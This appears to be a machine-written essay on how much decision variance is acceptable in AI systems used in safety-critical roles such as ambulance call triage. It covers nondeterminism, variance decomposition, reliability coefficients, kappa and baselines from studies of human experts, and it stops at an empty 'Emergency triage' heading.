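# How Much Behavioural Variance Is Acceptable in AI Systems Used in Safety-Critical Roles

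## What behavioural variance is and where it comes from

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to sort emergency calls by urgency. A 58-year-old man calls to report a tight chest and an aching jaw, and the service runs the transcript of the call through the system twice. The first time, the system sends an ambulance immediately. The second time, it puts him in a queue for a nurse to call back, although neither his condition nor the transcript has changed.

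Behavioural variance is how much a system's decisions differ when the features that should determine them stay the same. Safety-critical roles, such as sorting emergency calls, are those in which errors injure people or cause large losses. Engineers in such fields have traditionally tried to allow no variance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveyed aviation, nuclear power and similar industries and found that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically. Systems built on language models do not generally meet that standard, so anyone who wants to use one in a safety-critical role has to decide how much variance is acceptable.

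A run is one execution of a system on one case. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that end in different decisions. If ten runs on the man's call send an ambulance eight times and queue him twice, then 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 36%. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as escalating when unsure (passing the case to a human or raising its priority). A strong disposition does not guarantee a low flip rate. If a system escalates each unclear call 95% of the time, about one in ten pairs of runs on the same call will still disagree.

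### Sources of variation

Two decisions on the same case can differ because of random sampling of words, computation that varies with server load, the wording of the case, the surrounding context, or an update to the model. A deployer, the organisation using the system, can switch off sampling and load effects if it runs the model on its own machines, but often cannot switch off either if it rents the model from a provider. It can keep the context fixed during a test, but hardly while the system is in service. It cannot control how callers word their cases, and it can postpone an update but rarely refuse one permanently.

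Sampling is the easiest of these to see. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and separate software called the decoder picks one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example from customer support in which the next token is one of four actions: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) or denying the request (−1.0). The probability of an action with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all four actions. T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low.

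At a temperature of 1, the four probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that samples from them will escalate the same request one time in five, and two runs will choose different actions about 53% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading action's probability rises to 87% and disagreement between runs falls to about 24%. At zero, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so there is no random draw. Small differences matter more when a model works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results, because one different token can change a database query, and every later step then starts from different information.

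Some providers no longer let customers turn the temperature down. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes to the AI company's services, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request uses any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the setting can cause the same error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which appeared in October 2026. Developers on the forum of OpenAI, another large provider, keep a table of such restrictions in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. According to the table, the reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings.

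Even where a provider allows a temperature of zero, the output may vary, as Anthropic tells developers in its documentation. The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the earlier standard explanation, that graphics processors finish their parallel sums in an unpredictable order, is mostly not what happens. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the paper's conclusion that varying load is the primary reason why nearly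 all such services give varying output, on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips. The decision about the man with the tight chest could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different completions. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. The experimenters then substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The first version of these routines increased the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42. An ambulance service could probably accept that delay, but it would have to run the model itself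 or persuade its provider to make the change.

Numerical noise of this kind affects some cases more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes and found negligible variation near 0 and 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that, under greedy decoding, a difference in the last digit changes the chosen token only when the two top scores are nearly equal. The noise is therefore most likely to change decisions on which the system was already close to undecided. The amount of variation also differs between models. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated prompts at temperature zero gave different text about a quarter of the time for one model and under a tenth of the time for another, though different text can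 contain the same decision.

Wording is a separate source of variance, because the input changes, but in ways that should not matter. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) collects examples, including moral judgments that shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". A deployer can keep its own instructions and the transcript format constant, but it cannot control how callers word their reports. To test for this source, a clinician would have to agree beforehand that two versions of a call deserve the same decision, since a caller who reports "pressure" may be describing a different symptom from one who reports "pain".

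The context of a decision includes the earlier conversation, any documents or records the system has looked up, the tools available to it and the time of day. Engineers sometimes try to make a system repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing. They suggest replaying recorded context and tool results, which works well in a test. In live service, the context changes from minute to minute, and some of those changes should affect the decision. For example, the number of free ambulances may properly affect how the system ranks a call, but notes left in memory from the previous caller should not.

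A deployer can usually prevent variance from updates by requesting a specific version of a model, but only for as long as the provider keeps that version running. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, about fourteen months after the date in that version's name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page warns that preview models may be withdrawn with as little as two weeks' notice, although some customers can buy continued access after a shutdown. A deployer that requests a general name such as OpenAI's "chat-latest" gets a model that the company regularly updates. Lin therefore advises researchers to record the version and date of every query. An ambulance service would benefit from doing the same, because a flip rate measured on one version is no evidence about its successor.

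### Consistency and correctness

A system that queued every caller with chest pain would have a flip rate of zero but would be wrong every time. Lin cites a set of puzzles about what a person in a story believes, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object in the story lay on a box instead of in it. At 0%, the model always fails, so there is no variation in whether it succeeds. It therefore makes sense to measure consistency and correctness separately. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) does this with multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter that is easy to check for both.

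For outcomes that are simply success or failure, there is an exact way to relate the two. Let pᵢ be the probability that the system succeeds on case i, and let p be the average of pᵢ over all cases, in other words the system's accuracy. If someone picks a case at random and runs the system once, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). That total splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

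The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the within-case variance, which measures how much results vary between runs on the same case. The variance of pᵢ is the between-case variance, which measures how much the failure rate varies from case to case. The equation holds because the within-case part equals p minus the average of pᵢ², the between-case part equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², and their sum is p − p².

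Two hypothetical systems, A and B, are both 90% accurate. System A always fails the same tenth of cases, while System B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any given case.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Within-case variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Between-case variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 18% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over three independent runs | 90% | 97.2% |

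With only two possible decisions, two runs on case i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the flip rate over many runs is twice the within-case variance. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency with a closely related score, the average of (2pᵢ − 1)². System A scores a perfect 1 and System B scores 0.64.

System A is not obviously better than System B. It will fail the same tenth of callers however often they ring, and if those callers share a dialect or a rare condition, all the harm falls on one group. Running a system three times and taking the majority answer removes most of System B's errors but does nothing for System A. However, once the service knows which calls System A gets wrong, it can send them to a human dispatcher. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems right once somebody has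 identified the failing cases. Until then, the service can predict System A's failures no better than System B's, and System A's perfect consistency score doesn't reveal them.

Making a system fully deterministic reduces the within-case variance to zero, because every pᵢ becomes either 0 or 1. But if accuracy stays at 90%, the total variance is still 0.09, all of it now between cases, and callers are no safer. The failures need not form a recognisable group either, since slightly different wording might have tipped a close case the other way. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing deterministic output on language models at all. An ambulance service still has a good reason to want it, because investigators could replay a fatal decision exactly and look for its cause. But a flip rate of zero that comes from fixing the computation is not evidence that the system's judgment is stable.

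A tester cannot distinguish System A from System B with one run per case, because each case then shows only a success or a failure. With K runs per case, the simple estimate of within-case variance is too low by a fraction 1/K, and the missing part is counted as between-case variance. For System B, five runs per case would give average estimates of 0.072 within cases and 0.018 between them. Multiplying the within-case estimate by K/(K − 1) corrects it. The split also depends on whether the tester counts two wordings of a call as one case or two. If a system has more than two options, such as four levels of urgency, it can flip between two wrong answers without any change in its success rate, so the tester also needs the flip rate.

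### Three places to set a limit

A limit on a trait restricts how much a disposition, such as caution when unsure, may vary from one situation to another. A limit on a type of decision restricts the flip rate for one kind of choice, such as whether to send an ambulance to a caller with chest pain. A limit on the worst cases restricts how often the most harmful outcomes may occur, such as a cardiac arrest left waiting in the queue, regardless of how the system behaves on average. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

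## Measurement theory: reliability coefficients and agreement thresholds

A regulator or deployer who wants to limit how much an AI system's decisions vary needs a numerical threshold, and may look for one that is already established. Psychologists and educational testers have used such thresholds for decades. Their reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a test distinguishes between the people who take it, with common cut-offs at .70, .80, .90 and .95. Researchers who compare two raters use similar cut-offs for kappa, a measure of agreement. If an ambulance service read "reliability .93" in a supplier's brochure, it would need to know where these cut-offs come from to judge whether .93 was good enough.

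### True scores and error

Classical test theory begins with the equation X = T + E, where X is the score a person gets, T is the person's true score and E is the error. The true score is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, so the errors average out to zero. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, reject the idea that a true score is the real amount of whatever the test aims to measure. If an examiner marks left-handed pupils five points too low every time, their true scores fall by five points and the error does not grow. Likewise, if a triage system always underrates callers with a certain dialect, the underrating is part of their true scores and does not count as error.

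Nobody can give a person the same test endlessly, because people remember, learn and tire. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2015) describes endless repetition as a thought experiment in which someone brainwashes the test taker between sittings. The experiment is practical with an AI system that keeps no memory between runs. A tester can run the transcript of one call a thousand times and measure the spread of the results, whereas psychologists must infer the size of the error from how scores vary across a group.

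To do that, they assume that errors are random and unrelated to true scores. The variances then add up (σ²X = σ²T + σ²E), and the reliability coefficient r is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

r = σ²T / σ²X = 1 − σ²E / σ²X

Under the theory's assumptions, r also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test, so testers can estimate it by giving both versions to the same people. They can also give one version twice, or calculate coefficient alpha from a single sitting by measuring how strongly the answers to different questions vary together. The methods differ in which errors they detect. Alpha misses any change from one day to the next, and Lee and Harris warn that it will probably be too high for anyone who wants to generalise across days.

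When cases replace people, the formula has the same form as the split into between-case and within-case variance. Systems A and B are both 90% accurate, but System A has a reliability coefficient of 1 because it always fails the same cases, while System B has a coefficient of 0 because it fails at random.

### Where the cut-offs came from

Researchers usually credit the .70 cut-off to the psychologist Jum Nunnally and the 1978 edition of his textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked what the book says and searched 11 journals of management and organisational psychology from 2000 to 2004 for citations of it. They found 90, of which 40 cited the book for the .70 rule. Eight of those 40 then reported scales below .70.

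Nunnally tied each reliability threshold to a use. In early-stage research, .70 was enough, because accepting it saves time and energy. Basic research, which examines correlations and differences between group averages, needed .80. For practical decisions that depend on one person's exact score, Nunnally found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted", and set .90 as the minimum and .95 as the desirable standard. Lance and colleagues conclude that nearly all the studies in their search should have cited .80.

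The lowest figure had also changed since the 1967 edition, in which Nunnally accepted .50 or .60 for early research. The 1994 edition added a warning never to switch to a less valid measure just because it is more reliable, which applies to a deployer comparing triage systems on consistency alone. Lance and colleagues call the .70 cut-off arbitrary and say that adequate reliability will always be a judgment call. An ambulance service that still wanted to follow Nunnally should use a minimum of .90, because whether to send an ambulance is a high-stakes decision about an individual.

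### The standard error of measurement

A coefficient has no units, so .90 does not tell a reader how far off a score may be. Rearranging the formula for r gives the error variance, σ²E = σ²X(1 − r). Its square root is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's observed score and true score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. The table uses an SD of 15, as on most IQ tests.

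| Reliability | Nunnally's use for it | Standard error | Chance of failing with a true score 3 points above the pass mark | The same, 10 points above | People whose result changes at a second sitting (pass mark at the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | Early research | 8.2 | 36% | 11% | 25% |
| .80 | Basic research | 6.7 | 33% | 7% | 20% |
| .90 | Decisions about individuals, minimum | 4.7 | 26% | 2% | 14% |
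| .95 | Decisions about individuals, desirable | 3.4 | 19% | 0.1% | 10% |

The percentages hold if errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everybody. The last column also requires true scores to be normally distributed, and the share is then arccos(r)/π.

Someone whose true score is 3 points above the pass mark will fail more than a third of the time when reliability is .70, and almost a fifth of the time when it is .95. Someone whose true score is exactly on the pass mark will fail half the time whatever the coefficient, because even a tiny error can change the result. Better reliability therefore reduces the number of people at risk of a wrong result, but does little for those closest to the mark.

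The last column gives the flip rate. A test that met Nunnally's desirable standard would still give one person in ten a different result the second time if the pass mark lay at the average. Moving the mark away from the average lowers the overall rate, since fewer people score near it, but the rate among those who passed the first time can be much higher. For example, a triage system might score each call for urgency, with a crew sent immediately to calls more than two standard deviations above the average, or about 2.3% of them. With a coefficient of .95 and the same assumptions, only about 1.3% of all calls would change category on a second run, but about 30% of the calls that got a crew the first time would not get one the second time. With a coefficient of .90, that share is about 41%.

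Some specialists think that the coefficient should not govern decisions about individuals. Sijtsma and van der Ark call it misguided to treat a test as precise enough for individuals once its coefficient passes .80 or .90, and tell researchers to consider the standard error instead. *Tests as Measurements*, a chapter of a National Research Council report on high-stakes school tests, also calls the standard error more useful for most purposes, particularly for decisions about individual students. The main reason is that the coefficient depends on who else took the test. A test with a standard error of 4.7 has a coefficient of .90 in a group whose SD is 15. With the same standard error, and so equally precise individual scores, its coefficient is .60 in a more uniform group with an SD of 7.5 and .975 in a very mixed group with an SD of 30.

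Nunnally was closer to this view than the criticism suggests. He justified the strict minimum by pointing out that even at a reliability of .90, the standard error is almost a third of the standard deviation. But the standard error is in the units of one scale, so it can't be compared across scales, and it is an average over everyone tested. Lee and Harris therefore want testers to pay more attention to the conditional standard error, which measures the error at each score level. For a decision with a cut-off, the error near the cut-off matters most. A triage system may be steady on sprained ankles and cardiac arrests but erratic on vague chest pain, where the decision is hard, and an average over all calls would understate its error on the hard ones.

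### Several sources of error at once

The E in X = T + E combines all sources of error. This discards a lot of information about an AI system, because variation from random sampling, wording, context and version changes calls for different remedies. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates these sources. An investigator lists the conditions that could acceptably have been different, treats each kind of condition as a facet, and estimates how much variance each facet adds. The universe score, which is the average over all acceptable conditions, replaces the true score.

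The investigator has to decide what counts as acceptable. An ambulance service might include two phrasings of the same symptom but leave out the number of free ambulances. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies a simple version of the method to benchmark questions, splitting the variance in whether answers are correct into question difficulty, sensitivity to wording, and variation between runs.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a fuller example with simulated data. Three models use a scale from 0 to 5 to score 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model scores every request five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, which makes 7,200 scores in total.

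| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Models ranking the requests differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Variation between runs, and residual error | 0.108 | 6.7% |
| Some models harsher overall | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Rankings that depend on the combination of model and wording | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Some wordings harsher overall | 0.053 | 3.3% |
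| Wordings ranking the requests differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Harshness of a wording that depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |

A tester who only repeats runs will measure an error variance of 0.108, which is a standard error of 0.33 points. Scores from different runs agree so closely (.93 on a common measure) that most researchers would stop testing at that point. The variance from all sources of error together is 0.525, which is a standard error of 0.72 points, more than twice as large.

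Generalizability theory has two coefficients because some errors matter only for certain decisions. If the scores are only used to rank requests, a model that is equally harsh to all of them doesn't change the ranking. The generalizability coefficient leaves such errors out, and for one model, one wording and one run it is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = .74. If the scores have to meet a fixed threshold, harshness can push a request below it. The index of dependability therefore counts every source of error, which gives 1.089/(1.089 + 0.525) = .67. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) also recommends this absolute kind of reliability for model scores that have to meet fixed thresholds. Most triage rules use such thresholds, since a caller with a suspected heart attack should get an ambulance however urgent the other calls are.

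The distinction can matter considerably in practice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark student essays, including 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (.47 to .56), so by that measure the models were almost interchangeable. But the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and scores shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points. A service that kept the same threshold after such an update would in effect be applying a different one. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and an ambulance service could rescore a fixed set of calls in the same way.

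Knowing the sources of variance also helps in choosing a remedy. In Kishore's simulation, averaging five runs of one model with one wording raises dependability only from .67 to .71, while averaging single runs over four wordings and three models raises it to .90. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated runs made a model's marks more stable but not more accurate, because averaging does not remove their bias.

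The largest source of error varies from case to case. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied AI judges that decide whether other models' answers are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average safety rating, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. The variance of single verdicts between runs was 0.001 for specialised advice but 0.033 for sex crimes. Doubling these variances gives flip rates of about 0.2% and 6.6%, a difference that an overall figure for the benchmark would hide. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend explicit statistical models for AI benchmarks, partly because these let evaluators break down the variance.

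### One system and no population

A reliability coefficient compares measurement error with real differences between the people tested. Sijtsma and van der Ark point out that it is zero if everyone has the same true score, however precise the test. An ambulance service has only one AI system, so there are no differences between systems to compare with the error. To calculate a coefficient, a tester has to use other AI models, or the cases the system decides, in place of the people.

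*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models. It reports coefficients of .93 to .97 for a questionnaire on which the models describe themselves, well above "the conventional" .70, and notes that stability across a model's runs is fundamentally different from the stability of a person tested twice. The coefficients show that the questionnaire separates these 25 models consistently. If the researchers replaced the most unusual models with near-copies of the others, the coefficients would probably fall, even though the remaining models would behave as before. An ambulance service needs to know whether its system will treat the same caller the same way twice, not whether it is reliably more cautious than 24 others.

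Using a human population as the reference does not work either. *Position* (2025) argues that a language model does not come from the population on which psychologists calibrated their tests, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, so its score does not have the usual meaning. Researchers also disagree on what a single model corresponds to, and they report different measurements as "reliability". According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), many treat one model as a population of responses to different prompts, while others treat it as an individual and check whether its answers stay consistent after small changes to the test.

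Using cases as the population is closer to what a deployer needs, but it makes the coefficient depend on the mix of cases. Suppose a triage system's urgency score for the same call varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Over all calls, from sprained ankles to cardiac arrests, the scores have a standard deviation of 25, so the coefficient is 1 − 5²/25² = .96. Over calls about vague chest pain, the standard deviation is 7 and the coefficient is 1 − 5²/7² = .49. A supplier could raise the first figure by adding more obvious cases to the test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 44.7% of the variance in an AI judge's scores was noise within questions. That is a good reason to distrust small differences between single scores, but the percentage would be lower for the same judge on a more varied set of questions.

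The coefficient can be zero even for an excellent system. If a system has a 99.9% chance of sending an ambulance to each genuine cardiac arrest, its success rate does not vary between cases. All of the small variance lies within cases, so r = 0.

The choice between one model and many also matters in generalizability theory. Kishore explains that investigators can treat the models in a study as a sample from all suitable models or as fixed. If the models are fixed, their peculiar rankings no longer count as error. With the variances in Kishore's simulation, fixing the model raises the dependability of one model, one wording and one run from .67 to .81, without any change in the scores. Messing prefers to treat judges as fixed because people choose them deliberately, which suits an ambulance service with one system. But the higher figure describes only how consistently that model applies its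 own standard.

The standard error and the flip rate avoid most of these difficulties because they do not divide the error by differences between people, models or cases. Their averages still depend on which cases the tester includes, so a service would have to report them separately for chest pain and sprained ankles.

### Agreement between raters

Many safety-critical decisions put a case in a category and involve no score. For these, researchers usually measure how often two raters agree. But two raters who sorted calls at random would also agree on some of them, and kappa corrects for this:

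κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. If two dispatchers each send an ambulance to half of all calls and agree on 80% of them, pₑ is .50 and kappa is .60. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Three related measures cover other kinds of data. Weighted kappa counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement, which suits a scale with four levels of urgency. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variance in numerical scores lies between cases. It has several forms, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses one that counts it as disagreement when one rater scores everything higher than another. Krippendorff's alpha, a different statistic from coefficient alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of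 observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and any type of scale, even when some ratings are missing. Kishore points out that each measure handles only one source of variation at a time, so a high value across runs is not evidence of agreement across wordings.

For two runs of the same system on yes-or-no decisions, kappa is a reliability coefficient. Let W be the within-case variance and V the total variance. Over many cases, the runs agree with probability 1 − 2W, and chance agreement is 1 − 2V. Putting these into the formula gives κ = 1 − W/V, which is the between-case share of the variance. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases, just as r does.

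The statisticians Landis and Koch published the best-known labels for kappa in 1977. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* (Foroohar, Tosti and colleagues, 2011) lists them as follows.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to .20 | Slight |
| .21 to .40 | Fair |
| .41 to .60 | Moderate |
| .61 to .80 | Substantial |
| .81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

In a study of agreement between surgeons about shoulder fractures, Foroohar and colleagues call the categories arbitrary but use them because orthopaedic researchers recognise them. Other fields use different thresholds. For automated essay scoring, Kishore cites a benchmark of .70 for weighted kappa. In content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories, Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least .80 and accepts .667 only for tentative conclusions. Some methodologists in health care also require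 a kappa of at least .80 to call agreement strong. Hariharan, Timko and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine*, mention a more lenient proposed minimum of .40 for tests in clinical use.

Researchers also carry thresholds over from one statistic to another without checking that they fit. Organisational researchers use an index called r_wg to decide whether team members agree closely enough to average their answers, and they commonly require .70. Many cite a 1984 paper for this rule, but Lance and colleagues found that the paper recommends no cut-off. They traced the rule partly to a 1987 personal communication, which a later author cited while remarking that Nunnally had given the same figure for reliability. But r_wg measures agreement, not reliability. When researchers tested 25 language models against .70,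 the threshold was already in use well outside the early-stage psychological research it came from.

### Rare events

Agreement is hardest to interpret when the important category is rare, as it is for most emergencies. Suppose two raters each read 1,000 calls and flag 10 as possible cardiac arrests, and no call appears on both lists. They agree on the 980 calls that neither of them flagged, which is 98%. By chance, both would flag a call with probability .01 × .01 = .0001, and neither would flag it with probability .99 × .99 = .9801, so pₑ = .9802. Then:

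κ = (.9800 − .9802) / (1 − .9802) ≈ −.01

The raters did not agree on a single emergency, even though they agreed on 98% of the calls. A program that never flagged anything would agree with either rater on 99% of them. Kappa correctly reveals the problem in this example, because it is slightly below zero, meaning that the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Kappa can also mislead, because its value depends on how common emergencies are. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of real emergencies and wrongly flag 5% of other calls, and their mistakes are independent. If half the calls are emergencies, their kappa is .72, which Landis and Koch would label substantial. If 1% of the calls are emergencies, the same error rates give a kappa of .13, which they would label slight. Partly for this reason, Foroohar and colleagues advise caution in comparing kappas from different studies.

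Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most results fall in one category, as Hariharan and colleagues found when pairs of physical therapists examined the necks of 51 patients. On one test, the therapists agreed about 82% of the patients, but kappa was only .31. Most results were negative, and the published counts imply that both therapists found the same problem in only three patients. On other tests, every result was negative, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero. The researchers also reported an adjusted kappa, which fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories. For the test with a kappa of .31, the adjusted value was .65.

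That adjustment would be dangerous in an ambulance service. For the two raters who never flagged the same call, the adjusted kappa is 2 × .98 − 1 = .96, which is almost perfect on the scale of Landis and Koch. Reporting agreement on the flags themselves is safer. Of the 10 calls that one rater flagged, the other flagged none. If they had shared 5 of the 10, agreement on the flags would be 50% and the unadjusted kappa would be .49. With one more shared call, they would be 60% and .60. Both measures depend on the few flagged calls, however many routine calls the sample contains.

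### What a limit for AI can borrow

Nunnally's reasoning applies to AI better than his numbers do. He argued that the required precision depends on what the score is used to decide. By that reasoning, a triage system needs a stricter limit on variance when nobody reviews its decisions than when a nurse phones back within minutes and can correct them. Under generalizability theory, the limit should also name the conditions over which it applies. "A flip rate below 1%" could refer to repeated runs of one transcript or to any wording that clinicians accept as equivalent, and the second is much harder to achieve.

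The cut-offs would permit more variation than their labels suggest. If one system is run twice on the same calls, a call flagged on the first run goes unflagged on the second with probability (1 − κ)(1 − p), where p is the share of calls that the system flags. If p is 1%, a system that just meets the strict norm of κ = .80 will fail to flag about one in five of the flagged calls on the second run, though only 0.4% of all calls change status between the runs. Someone who knew only one of these figures could easily judge the system unusable or nearly perfect, depending on which figure it was.

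None of the measures accounts for harm. In its usual form, kappa counts a missed cardiac arrest and an unnecessary ambulance as the same disagreement, and a system that missed the same arrests every time could score a perfect 1. A service would have to set separate limits for the two mistakes and check both against what happened to the callers. It could also better judge whether losing one flag in five is tolerable if it knew how often qualified dispatchers change their own decisions when they hear the same call again.

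## Studies of how consistent human experts are

Researchers measure the consistency of human experts in two ways. They give one expert the same case again after an interval and count how often the decision changes, or they give the same case to several experts and count how often they disagree. Either rate could serve as a human baseline, which is the measured consistency of qualified people doing the same task. An AI system's flip rate corresponds to the first rate. Experts usually disagree with each other more often than they change their own decisions, and this disagreement matters to a caller whose treatment depends on which dispatcher answers the phone.

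### Fingerprints and biopsies

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured how often fingerprint examiners repeated their own decisions and how often they agreed with each other. They gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without saying that the pairs were repeats. Each pair had one print of the kind people leave at crime scenes and one controlled print from a known person. An examiner could decide that both came from the same finger (an identification), rule that out (an exclusion), or call the comparison inconclusive.

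The examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications and about 90% of their exclusions. On comparisons they had rated difficult, they repeated 69% of identifications, and other examiners made the same identification 55% of the time. A triage system that just met the strict norm of κ = .80 could, on a second run, fail to flag about one in five of the calls it flagged the first time. It would be less consistent than the examiners were overall, since they failed to repeat about one identification in nine, but more consistent than they were on difficult comparisons.

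Nearly all the changes involved prints on which examiners also disagreed with each other. Examiners were initially unanimous about whether to identify 257 of 389 matching pairs. On retest, at least one examiner changed that decision for only 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. The time between tests mattered much less. Examiners judging whether a crime-scene print was good enough to identify anyone repeated 92% of their decisions after a median of seven days and 90% after seven months.

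Most changes were to or from "inconclusive", which is much less serious than a reversal. Of 265 correct identifications, examiners changed 20 to no conclusion and 9 to exclusions, which wrongly ruled out the person who had left the print. Switching to "inconclusive" is similar to a triage system escalating an unclear call, so a limit on variance based on these data should count the 9 exclusions separately from the other 20 changes.

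Pathologists show a similar pattern. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists read 60 slides each, from a pool of 240 cases. They compared the 6,900 readings with diagnoses agreed by a panel of three experts. The readings matched the panel's diagnosis 96% of the time for invasive cancer but only 48% of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer. The panel members were unanimous on only 75% of cases before they discussed them. Forty-nine pathologists also read a set of 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart, so the study measured consistency both between pathologists and within the same pathologist over time.

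| Decision | Same expert repeats it | Different experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint identification, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Fingerprint identification, difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Fingerprint exclusion, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Fingerprint exclusion, difficult | 70% | 50% |
| Breast biopsy, invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Breast biopsy, cancer confined to the ducts | 84% | 79% |
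| Breast biopsy, atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Breast biopsy, benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Averages from such studies depend heavily on the choice of cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and of cancer confined to the ducts, and the readings matched the panel 75.3% of the time overall. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm 92.3% of readings in ordinary practice. A supplier could make a mediocre system look better than pathologists by testing it on ordinary biopsies and comparing its score with the 75.3%, so a fair baseline requires the people and the system to decide the same cases.

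Measured agreement also depends on how it is counted. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to examine 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, but a single dissent was enough to exclude a lesion from that figure. The published counts imply that any two of the eight agreed on roughly four lesions in five. For melanomas that had not yet become invasive, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73.

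When a decision depends on a cut-off, where the cut-off is set also affects how consistent human experts are. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored 15 lung cancer samples for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment, then scored them again on a second day. They changed 4.1% of results when the cut-off for a positive result was 1%, and 8.6% when it was 50%. The pathologists and samples were the same, so a baseline for human consistency measured at one cut-off would be wrong for the other.

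### Emergency triage

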